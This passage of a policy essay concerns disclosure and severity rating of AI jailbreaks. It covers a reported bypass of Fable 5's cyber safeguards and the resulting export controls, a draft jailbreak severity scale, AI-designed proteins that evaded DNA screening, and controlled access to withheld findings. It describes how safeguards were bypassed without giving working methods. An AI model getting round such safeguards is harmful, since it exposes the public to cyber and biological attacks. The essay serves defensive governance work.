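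Anthropic's dashboard suggests one way to keep withheld findings from disappearing. For each software bug, it publishes a hash, a kind of fingerprint computed from the bug's details. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but it would no longer match them if Anthropic later changed them. On 2 November the dashboard's list had 7,349 entries, some for bugs that Anthropic had not yet reported to the maintainers. An AI developer could do the same for hazardous findings, and an inspector allowed to read one could confirm that the text hadn't changed since the developer recorded it.

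The hash doesn't prove the dates in Anthropic's ledger, which come from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash appeared. A developer could also leave a finding out of the ledger, so the finder should keep a copy of the hash. The public can't judge how bad a finding is from its hash, so each entry would need a severity rating and a note of whether the flaw still works.

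Someone should also reread the withheld findings, perhaps once a year, and release any jailbreaks that no longer work on any model, including old downloaded copies.

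## Who judges how dangerous a finding is

A severity rating is useful only if people agree on how to assign it, and they don't agree on how to rate AI jailbreaks. In June 2026, Anthropic thought a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was minor, while the US government treated it as a threat to national security. All the model's users lost access to it for almost three weeks because of the dispute. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale that might help with the next such dispute.

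According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to everyone with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to only a small number of defenders in Project Glasswing.

### Who told whom, and when

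Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5's safeguards and found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities when it should have refused. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. The exact date isn't public, and on 15 June Fortune (2026) described it as still unclear when Amazon had first contacted Anthropic and why it had tested the model. If the tests began after the release, Anthropic knew about the finding for at most two days before the government heard about it.

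On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a scheduled call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. People familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy also raised a wider worry about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models.

At least five other companies called senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). It is unclear whether they had found their own jailbreaks. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) mentions reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, but Anthropic believed the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

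The two sides disagree about what happened on Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models and didn't explain the threat. Herrera and Nolan's source also said there had been no earlier warning. No public record shows which account is right.

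The formal order reached the company at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, wherever they lived. US export rules can treat sharing technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban also covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground" because those powers were not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

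Amazon first reported the finding to Anthropic, the model's maker, which is how coordinated disclosure normally begins. But there is no sign that the two companies had agreed on a deadline for Anthropic to respond, or that a coordinator had checked the finding, before Jassy spoke to a cabinet member. Telling the government was defensible in itself. O'Brien and colleagues want officials to hear about dangerous capabilities early, though in their plan a clearinghouse assesses each report before anyone acts on it. President Trump had ordered Bessent on 2 June to form a clearinghouse for software bugs, but it wasn't running yet, so Bessent learned of the jailbreak by phone.

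### Three accounts of one report

In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic complained that the government had given it only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a report it believed was behind the order, and saw a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without a bypass. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and other testers had spent thousands of hours on Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. It warned that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases in the industry.

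David Sacks, who co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, gave the administration's account on X on Saturday. According to Tom's Hardware, he said the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration had then acted "reluctantly" and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic patched the flaw. He called the issue serious but thought it "should be easily resolved". A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the episode by pausing access.

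Katie Moussouris read the Amazon paper after Anthropic shared it with her privately and asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she argued that Fable 5 had done ordinary defensive work and that this was not a bypass. She thought Anthropic could not remove the behaviour without making the model worse at repairing software. CyberScoop reported that dozens of security experts signed an open letter against the controls. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not read the paper. Their letter is good evidence of how security professionals regard such restrictions, but little evidence of how serious this finding was.

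Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Anthropic and Moussouris looked at what Fable 5 had produced, while the administration seems to have started from what the underlying model could do. An official told Axios that other companies' models were not national security threats because they fell short of Mythos, and that anything at that level would have to go through the administration. On that view, even a harmless bypass is alarming because it suggests that the safeguards keeping the public from using Mythos's abilities can fail.

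Officials reportedly wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic responds that some safeguards will always fail, so it uses several layers of them. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* cites a proof, published the same month by NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. A government that banned a model after any bypass would eventually have to ban every capable model, so it needs a way to tell a serious bypass from a minor one.

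The people making that judgement in June all had something at stake. Anthropic had filed paperwork to go public after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion, so the recall of its flagship model was very bad for the company. The administration had been fighting with Anthropic for months. It had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Sacks had accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Senator Mark Warner asked publicly whether national security was really the reason for the order.

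Moussouris had interests on both sides. Anthropic had chosen her as a reader and her company sells help with handling vulnerabilities, but she also sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, the agency she was criticising. Amazon's interest is the hardest to work out. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose if the model failed, but it also runs a large cloud business whose customers would suffer from AI-assisted attacks.

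### Anthropic's comparison and its new classifier

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the report with the government and Amazon. It found that weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code that demonstrated how to exploit a vulnerability, which Anthropic had not mentioned in its statement of 12 June. Every model Anthropic tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

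The comparison is strong evidence that Fable 5's answers in the report gave attackers nothing new, but it is weaker evidence about the technique itself. According to Moussouris, the researchers used code with publicly known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted vulnerabilities. Results on that code can't show whether the technique would have helped Fable 5 find a difficult bug that no other model could find. Anthropic wrote that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but its post describes no trial on harder code. Such a trial would have addressed the government's worry much more directly.

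Anthropic also worked with the government to train a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable 5. The classifier causes more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic didn't publish how many more, so outsiders can't weigh them against the benefit.

Moussouris thinks the burden falls on the wrong people. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she points out that coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that most organizations will never qualify for Mythos. Attackers can use foreign and open models that US export controls don't cover.

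Anthropic's classification of the finding strengthens her objection. Its classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless, to be surer of catching the harmful ones, and Anthropic had made this "safety margin" larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It judged that the Amazon technique had got past the blocks only on requests within that margin. If so, the new classifier mostly stops people from doing things that Anthropic didn't consider dangerous. Adding the classifier may still have been worthwhile to get the model back.

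Anthropic reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong. Its agreement about the old safeguards is notable because the center belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He used the word "approve" even though Trump's order, issued ten days before the controls, had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

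### A new reporting programme and promises to the government

Anthropic launched a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to AI Frontiers, anyone can submit a report without signing an NDA and can tell other affected developers about the jailbreak. Finders aren't paid, but they can publish once they have coordinated the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic's bounty programme for CBRN jailbreaks pays participants but forbids them from discussing a jailbreak outside the programme without consent, even after it is fixed.

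AI Frontiers attributes the difference to outside pressure on Anthropic over cybersecurity rather than to the severity of the risks. The greater danger of biological material could explain some extra secrecy, but not a ban on mentioning a jailbreak that Anthropic has already fixed.

Anthropic also made several promises to the US government. When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will investigate quickly, notify officials and give them the new safeguards to test. It will send the government its threat reports before publication and join the clearinghouse. Before releasing a model that materially advances capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards and provide staff to help test both.

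These promises would have helped in June, when officials learned of the jailbreak from Amazon. But they are voluntary, and Anthropic set no specific deadline for the notifications. It also decides which jailbreaks are "significant". A company that regarded the Amazon finding as routine defensive work could have kept the promise in good faith without reporting it.

### The draft severity scale

In early July Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale resembles CVSS, the 0-to-10 rating for software vulnerabilities, but has only five levels, from CJS-0 for findings that are merely informational up to CJS-4 for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Four separate scores determine the level:

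| Axis | Question | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Scanners or weaker models can already do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | One vulnerability | Many targets and techniques |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort does it take to turn the technique into an attack? | Skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
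| Discoverability | How easily can an attacker get the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is already public |

Capability gain concerns skill in hacking, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A technique might require an expert prompter and still produce nothing of interest to an expert hacker. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain, because an attacker who has to pick out the few correct answers still supplies most of the expertise.

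The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Mitchell (2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*. A publicly shared prompt that turned off a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack would be CJS-4, while help with a harmless exercise found in common tutorials would be CJS-0.

The assessor can raise the provisional level but never lower it. Reasons to raise it include a single output dangerous enough to need its own response, no prospect of a fix soon, and the possibility of combining the jailbreak with other unfixed flaws. The rule against lowering the level protects the public from a developer playing down an embarrassing result after scoring. It doesn't protect against low initial scores, which the developer would also assign.

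For the worst jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic will start deploying temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also creating a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock.

### The same discovery at two dates

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in the logging tool Log4j, which many Java programs use. The vulnerability became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

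An attacker who had jailbroken a capable model that month and used it to find Log4Shell, when no other tool could, would have had a way into a large part of the internet that defenders didn't know about. The capability gain would therefore be very high. If the technique worked only for that one vulnerability, it would score zero for breadth, which would lower the total. But the assessor could then raise the level, because the draft specifically allows this for a new, hard-to-find, critical vulnerability in widely used software.

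If someone uses a jailbreak to find Log4Shell today, the capability gain is zero because every scanner already detects it. A zero on this axis ends the scoring, so the finding is rated CJS-0 however easy or well known the technique is. The model does the same thing as in the earlier case, but the tools available to everyone else have changed.

This is a sensible way for a developer to set priorities, since blocking a jailbreak achieves little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. It also makes severity levels go out of date. A jailbreak that deserved CJS-3 in the spring might deserve CJS-0 in the autumn if an open model can provide the same help by then. The rule against lowering a score must therefore apply to one assessment at a time, and every published level needs a date and a list of the tools it was compared with.

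A zero can also be falsely reassuring. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that in a demonstration he had used a less powerful Claude model to take over a machine with ransomware. A jailbreak that gave Fable 5's users the same help might score zero for capability gain, but the help would be just as harmful. The scale measures how much difference fixing one model would make, but a government deciding whether to warn hospitals needs to know what attackers can do with all the tools they have.

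### Scoring the Amazon finding

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon finding is CJS-0 because weaker models could do everything in the report. That makes the capability gain zero, which ends the scoring.

An official might dispute this and give the finding a low but positive score, arguing that the technique might work on harder code. The other axes would then count. Breadth would be above zero because the technique worked on several vulnerabilities. Ease of weaponization is debatable. Moussouris said the requests were the kind that defenders make every day, which suggests that the technique took no special skill with language models, but she also described several manual steps between the model's answers and the final scripts.

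The discoverability score would have risen to the maximum within days. On 11 June the technique was in a confidential report, but by 15 June journalists and Moussouris had described it publicly. The only change to Fable 5 in between was that nobody could use it any more.

Moussouris argued that Anthropic should leave the behaviour alone because it couldn't meaningfully be fixed, whereas the draft treats the absence of a near-term fix as a reason to raise the severity. Both positions make sense, since the difficulty of removing a behaviour is a good reason to leave it alone if it is harmless but makes it worse if it is harmful. The draft doesn't make clear whether an assessor may raise the severity of a finding whose capability gain is zero, so two people could follow it carefully and reach different levels.

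The scale would still have narrowed the argument in June. The answer depends almost entirely on whether the capability gain was zero, and a government laboratory could have checked that by trying the technique on harder code and comparing the results with those of other models. Anthropic and the government could have agreed on that test on Friday morning, and neither would have had to accept the other's interpretation of the report.

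### Which tools count as the baseline

The draft compares a jailbroken model with "comparable publicly deployed resources", including weaker AI models. It should specify whether those models have been jailbroken too. Suppose one technique defeats the safeguards of five companies' models and gives attackers the same serious help from each. Each company could claim that its own jailbreak adds nothing to what the other four already provide. All five would then score zero, even though a flaw shared by five models is worse than a flaw in one.

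0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* treats this case the opposite way. Its scoring system, from an AI bug bounty programme, rates a jailbreak as more severe the more models and companies it affects. It also considers how easily someone could redirect the technique to other purposes. This approach is clearly better for a transferable flaw. Anthropic could get most of the benefit more simply by comparing a jailbroken model only with what other tools will do when their safeguards are working.

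Even then, if one careless company released a powerful model with no safeguards, jailbreaks of other companies' similar models would immediately be scored as less severe under the CJS rules. The lower scores might be accurate, in that fixing those jailbreaks would do less good. But other developers would also have less reason to maintain their safeguards, and a regulator who read only the scores might conclude that the situation had improved.

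### How secrecy lowers the score

A jailbreak scores zero for discoverability if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential and the maximum if it is posted on social media. The finder's decision about disclosure can therefore change the jailbreak's severity level.

This is partly reasonable, because a developer should hurry more when attackers already have the method. But it rewards the wrong behaviour, since a finder who reports quietly may get a lower level and a slower response than one who posts the method online. If the developer also sets payments by level, the quiet finder earns less. And if Anthropic uses the level to decide which jailbreaks are significant enough to report to the government, officials may not hear about some of the most carefully handled findings until they leak.

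The draft also gives conflicting scores to a technique that is both confidential and easy to find. It assigns the full score to a method so obvious that it might as well be public, but zero to one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential. A technique that fits both descriptions should get the full score, because one person's silence doesn't stop others from finding it, and several people may already have done so, as duplicate reports of software bugs show.

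It would be better to rate how much harm an attacker could do with the jailbreak, using the first three axes, and to use a separate label for whether the method was secret, rediscovered or public. A change in the label could shorten the embargo or alert the developer's night staff without implying that the original finding had been minor. CVSS already makes a similar distinction between a vulnerability's lasting properties and facts that change over time.

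### What biology would require

The CJS scale covers only cybersecurity, and extending it to biological weapons would take more than changing the examples.

Capability gain would be much harder to measure in biology. Anthropic checked the Amazon finding by giving the same code to other models and seeing whether they found the same vulnerabilities. Nobody can safely check an answer about a pathogen by following it. Anthropic's virus-planning trial compared what novices could do with different tools, but a developer can't run a trial like that for every jailbreak. It would have to rely on specialists to judge the answers, and occasionally run a larger trial to check whether they were right.

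The scale would also need to give more weight to how much a jailbreak helps novices. In the cybersecurity version, the top score for capability gain goes to jailbreaks that produce expert-level work or speed up experts, but Anthropic's analysis of biological risk focuses mainly on people with a basic scientific education. A jailbreak that taught an expert nothing could still be catastrophic if it enabled thousands of people to do weapons work they could not otherwise attempt.

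Several answers might each be in a textbook and score zero, but together, in the right order and with the mistakes corrected, they could save a novice months. Assessors could therefore miss a serious danger if they applied the rule that a zero ends the scoring to one answer at a time. They should assess together all the answers a jailbreak can produce that would help someone build a weapon.

Breadth has a similar problem. A jailbreak that works for only one software vulnerability usually does limited damage, but one that works for only one pathogen might be enough for a pandemic. The draft notes that a broader jailbreak is more likely to cover every step of a multi-step attack. For biology, it would be much more useful to measure how many of the steps towards one weapon a jailbreak covers than how many different weapons it covers.

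The assumption that progress elsewhere lowers a finding's severity fails most badly in biology. Log4Shell became less dangerous as people patched their servers and updated scanners to detect it. If accurate weapon instructions became available from many models, the next jailbreak would add no capability, but the danger to the public would have increased. A biological scale should therefore include a second score for the total danger, so that an agency could still act on the wider problem when one company's jailbreak is rated low.

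Someone would also have to supply the expertise to judge a finding. AI Frontiers calls for developers to publish rubrics detailed enough for an outside specialist to apply, and mentions BioTIER as a standard that a biology rubric could build on. As Hersman pointed out, some of the relevant evidence is classified. A company's biologists might therefore disagree with a government's because they have seen different evidence.

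### Other scales, and who should keep the score

The most important development since July is a rating system for jailbreaks proposed by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reported on 10 November that the system would grade jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's four axes. The proposal could bring in competitors that had no part in the Glasswing draft. It is still only a proposal, and the companies writing it make the models it would grade.

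Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by those companies will lack credibility, just as people would doubt a software maker's rating of its own bugs. It favours a neutral standards body, ideally OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security. OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System had reached version 0.8 by the summer and covers many kinds of flaw, including poisoned training data and misbehaving agents. The article's author is a founding member of that project, as are representatives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, NIST and the NSA. The developers would still influence a standards body with that membership, but no single company could change the rules after a bad result.

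The same article raises a problem that a neutral owner wouldn't solve. A jailbreak of a customer-service chatbot and an identical jailbreak of an agent that controls a company's servers would get the same CJS level, although the agent could do far more damage. Software security has had the same problem. CISA recently stopped using CVSS scores to set federal deadlines for fixing bugs and switched to a decision process that takes more account of circumstances, such as whether attackers are using the bug. An AI developer could use a CJS level to judge how serious a technique is in general, but each business that uses the model would still have to work out how serious it is for its own systems.

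Another proposal would have the government rate the models themselves. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls on NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies to set hazard levels for AI within six months, like those the United States sets for nuclear facilities and dangerous pathogens. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each would require safeguards, which independent examiners would check.

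The administration's real concern in June was how much protection a model as capable as Mythos should have before the public can use it. With rules like these, officials could have settled that before the release. Amazon's report would then have raised a smaller question, whether the bypass was bad enough to put Fable 5 below the required standard. A severity scale for jailbreaks would complement the rules by helping to answer that.

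Someone also has to settle disputes about individual ratings. AI Frontiers would let the developer rate a report first, then let the finder appeal to an independent expert. The developer could overrule the expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count the decision in published statistics. This would discourage developers from routinely rating reports too low, with little added burden. An appeal would be too slow for a case like Fable 5, where the government allowed 90 minutes.

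In urgent cases, the developer, the finder and a government testing laboratory could each independently score the jailbreak on each axis within a day or two, while the developer temporarily blocked the reported technique. They could publish their scores without revealing the jailbreak method. If the scores differed only on capability gain, everyone would know to test that next. The temporary block would inconvenience some users, but much less than losing access to the model.

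A government would have to agree to this in advance. According to Herrera and Nolan, Politico reported in June that Anthropic and the administration were discussing a joint framework for judging when a jailbreak posed a serious danger. Anthropic's draft sets no level at which officials would restrict a model, and the company's published commitments include no procedure for when it and the government assign different levels.

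## Who may see the withheld details

When a finder or developer keeps a jailbreak or a dangerous answer from the public, some people still need to see it. Other developers need the jailbreak to test their own models, and reviewers need the evidence to check whether a claim is true. Each extra reader makes a leak more likely, so someone has to decide who may see which details.

### Four ways of sharing

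A finder can publish a summary and give a fuller private annex to a few readers, much as Anthropic did when METR reviewed its risk report, but everyone else then has to trust those readers.

Staged notice, as in OpenAI's plan for critical software flaws, means telling the people who can fix the problem first and the public last. This suits developers, who need the jailbreak itself to fix the flaw.

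A custodian is a trusted body that stores the material and decides who may have it. This helps when nobody yet knows who will need it. For example, a researcher may want to repeat the study in five years. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes similar controls for AI tools used in biology, with access depending on each tool's risk. NTI says managing access also makes it possible to oversee how people use the tools.

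People can also check material without receiving a copy. SOMAR, an archive of social media data at the University of Michigan, lets approved researchers use some datasets only inside a virtual workspace. Software can also do some of the checking. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a way to screen DNA orders while preserving privacy. A specialist assessing an AI flaw could read a dangerous answer on a custodian's computer and leave with only a verdict. Viewing without copying protects a large dataset better than a short jailbreak, which the viewer could memorise.

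### The proteins that got past DNA screening

The best-documented trial of these methods led to *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, 2025). The trial began in late 2023, when Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, was preparing for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. He and his colleague Bruce Wittmann used freely available AI design tools to generate thousands of altered versions of ricin, a poison. Nearly all of them passed the screening at four companies that make DNA to order, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025). The biosecurity lead of the National Security Council read the first write-up and advised Horvitz not to distribute it.

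Microsoft then worked confidentially with DNA companies and the makers of their screening software, much as it would handle a serious software vulnerability. In a Microsoft Research podcast, Wittmann said all the major screening platforms had a fix within a week or two. That fix might have worked only for ricin, so the group extended the test to 72 proteins, 62 of them toxins and 10 from viruses.

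The researchers generated a few hundred to a couple of thousand variants of each protein, but only on computers. They used software to predict which variants were most likely to work like the original, then counted how many of those each screening tool flagged. Before the fixes, the results varied widely and some tools flagged hardly any. Afterwards, the tools flagged 97% of these variants on average, according to the paper's preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*.

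An average can hide a weak tool. Nobody made the variants, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. A later laboratory study tested the design tools with harmless proteins. According to *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026), that study suggested that the design tools may not be good enough to make proteins that both work and get past the updated screening. The danger in 2023 may therefore have been smaller than the first result implied.

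Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues also gave four of the patched screening tools a harder test. Two did well without further changes, and the other two did better after updates. The researchers expect this kind of screening to become less effective as design tools improve, so the fix is probably temporary.

### Telling the suppliers, then the public

Around July 2024, once the team was confident in the fixes, it told DNA companies through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. The consortium has more than 40 members in ten countries, many of them competitors. They learned about the flaw and where to get the updated software at the same time.

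That was about nine months after the discovery, far longer than CERT/CC's 45 days. The early fix made the wait safer for companies that used the major platforms. Companies that used other software could have stayed exposed without knowing it, and companies outside the consortium might have heard even later.

Telling the public took longer. A preprint with few details came out in December 2024, and the *Science* paper followed in October 2025. Wittmann said the team wrote the paper within a month of finding the flaw, then spent one and a half to two years deciding what to include and how to release it.

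Much of the delay came from conflicting advice. Some experts wanted full disclosure so that other people could build defences, and some wanted to share nothing. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the DNA companies, described the review at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). He said the most cautious reviewers can have too much influence, because authors keep removing information until everyone is satisfied.

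Hypothetically, if each of ten reviewers independently has a 10% chance of objecting to a harmless passage, and one objection removes it, the passage has only a 35% chance of surviving. A better rule would require an objector to explain what the passage adds to public knowledge. At the same workshop, Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which develops AI models of proteins, said his company had asked its reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks. The reviewers agreed fairly easily. The company was asking about a different product, but the question probably helped them agree.

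But *Science* then rejected the first submission because the description was too vague for anyone to reproduce the work, The Tech reported. The authors needed a way to make the details available without publishing them, so they turned to a custodian.

### How IBBIS controls access

The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, holds the withheld material in three tiers:

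- the altered protein sequences
- the sequences together with a record of which ones the screening tools flagged
- the software that produced them

The record of flags is more sensitive than the sequences alone because it shows where screening still fails. The software would save an attacker from having to assemble the same tools.

Tessa Alexanian, the technical lead at IBBIS, said in the podcast that the authors had considered how much each item would help someone who already had all the public information. This let them restore to the final paper a good deal of what they had left out of the preprint. Signatories to a set of commitments on responsible protein design had told her that the study's data made its argument more convincing than earlier warnings.

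According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, applicants for access give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews the request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes nondisclosure terms. IBBIS can release material more widely once the risk has fallen, and another organization can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to pay for this indefinitely.

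Alexanian said most people with a good reason should be able to get the data, including those who can explain why they don't currently have an institution. IBBIS gives anyone it refuses a list of reasons, and the applicant can reply. That is much better than a silent refusal, but the reply goes back to IBBIS. Alexanian also co-wrote the study, and IBBIS receives money from Microsoft. A critic who wanted the data in order to challenge the paper might reasonably want somebody else to hear the appeal.

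IBBIS could reduce that worry by sending appeals to an outside expert and publishing how many requests it accepts and refuses. Neither Microsoft's announcement nor the 2026 follow-up, whose data IBBIS also holds, gives these figures. The nondisclosure terms should also let researchers announce that the original result was wrong, as long as they leave out the hazardous details.

### What made the DNA case manageable

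There were few DNA companies, and many of them already belonged to one consortium. They could also share a fix, because a company could install better screening software without understanding the design tools or holding the altered sequences. Microsoft could therefore keep the most dangerous material within a small group and still protect much of the industry.

IBBIS was willing to act as custodian and Microsoft to pay for an endowment, which most finders couldn't afford. Jaime Yassif of NTI told the National Academies workshop that independent academics and small start-ups lack the resources to build tiered access systems, and that government funders would have to help.

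As Alexanian pointed out, a protein design can't hurt anyone until somebody makes the protein, so the suppliers could block an attack even though the design tools stayed freely available. There might be no similar way to stop someone from following a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon from ordinary materials.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

AI developers have their own sharing arrangement, run by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. All its members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025. The agreement is an important exception to the lack of sharing that Longpre and colleagues found.

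The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information that members can share: flaws in models, such as jailbreaks; threats, including information about people trying to break into or manipulate a model; and dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Before the agreement, the Forum helped notify researchers at other companies about several jailbreaks that Anthropic was publishing.

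The recipients may use what they learn only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, including improving safeguards, testing models and planning for incidents. For example, Google could test Gemini with a jailbreak that Anthropic had shared. These limits matter because the members compete, and a company will share less if it expects a rival to profit from the information.

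Outsiders can learn very little about how well this works. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. In May the Forum called the first year's results promising and credited the sharing with concrete improvements at member companies. Neither document gives figures for how many jailbreaks were shared, how long they took to reach other members, or how many led to a fix. A commenter in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* noted that the full agreement isn't public either, so outsiders can't tell whether or how the Forum would enforce it.

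Amazon and Anthropic both belonged to the Forum when Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards in June 2026. Outsiders can't tell whether the agreement affected what followed. The Forum could publish yearly totals and typical delays without describing any jailbreaks.

The Forum also argues that taking part in voluntary sharing should not trigger a duty to report to regulators, because companies would then share less. This is a fair argument for early warnings and minor findings, but a poor reason to keep a serious weapons finding from regulators. A separate reporting rule could cover serious weapons findings without affecting how companies share everything else.

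### Who chooses the recipients

In the DNA case, Microsoft's team chose its first partners, consortium membership determined who heard next, and the IBBIS committee now decides on individual requests. Only the committee has a published process that lets a refused person respond. Under the Forum's agreement, members share with one another, but independent finders are not included. A finder who reports a transferable jailbreak to one member can ask whether it has told the others, but the company does not have to answer.

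The Forum also leaves out developers who may need the information most. The company behind Grok is not a member, although *AI Security Leaderboard* found many universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5. The Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models. A small company that trains its own model needs the jailbreak, but one that builds a product on a member's model may not, because the member can add protection on its own servers.

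A reasonable entry requirement would be a named contact and a secure way to store the report. The Frontier Model Forum proposes in its August 2025 report on outside assessments that assessors show they can protect sensitive information before they receive it, and that they receive only what they need. The same two rules would work for small developers. Strict security rules can also exclude people just because they have less money. Valda Vinson, an editor at *Science*, suggested at the National Academies workshop that scientists with fewer resources help design access systems, which would be a good way to find out which requirements they can't meet.

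Foreign developers face a bigger obstacle. In the *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that foreign rivals were copying the abilities of American models without their safeguards, and called this a threat to US infrastructure. He also asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows companies to share. An American company unsure about the law is unlikely to send a weapons-related jailbreak to a Chinese competitor.

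The competitor's users are still exposed, and so is everyone those users might harm. The first company could wait until its own model and its partners' models resist the jailbreak, then share the method without any dangerous answers. The recipient could then do little damage with it, at least to models whose developers control every copy. Each side might find it easier to deal with a neutral custodian outside both countries, and IBBIS's location in Geneva would help it fill that role. The companies would still need legal advice before sending anything abroad.

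### When someone leaks the material

The risk of a leak rises sharply with the number of recipients. If each has an independent 1% chance of leaking the material in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 6% with six recipients and 33% with 40. These figures are invented, and real recipients differ a great deal, but the added risk is why the DNA companies should get a software update and not the altered sequences.

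Tiered access limits the damage from a leak, since a person who has only the sequences can't leak the software. Nondisclosure agreements discourage careless sharing and give the custodian grounds for legal action, but they can't undo a leak. Microsoft's account of the IBBIS scheme describes such agreements but no plan for a leak.

A plan for leaks should name the person to call and require the custodian to tell the finder and all affected developers the same day. The developers would then treat the method as public and put temporary protections in place. Giving each recipient a slightly different copy would help trace the source of a leak. This would be harder with a short jailbreak, because a small change in wording might stop it from working.

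### A finding about a chatbot's weapons knowledge

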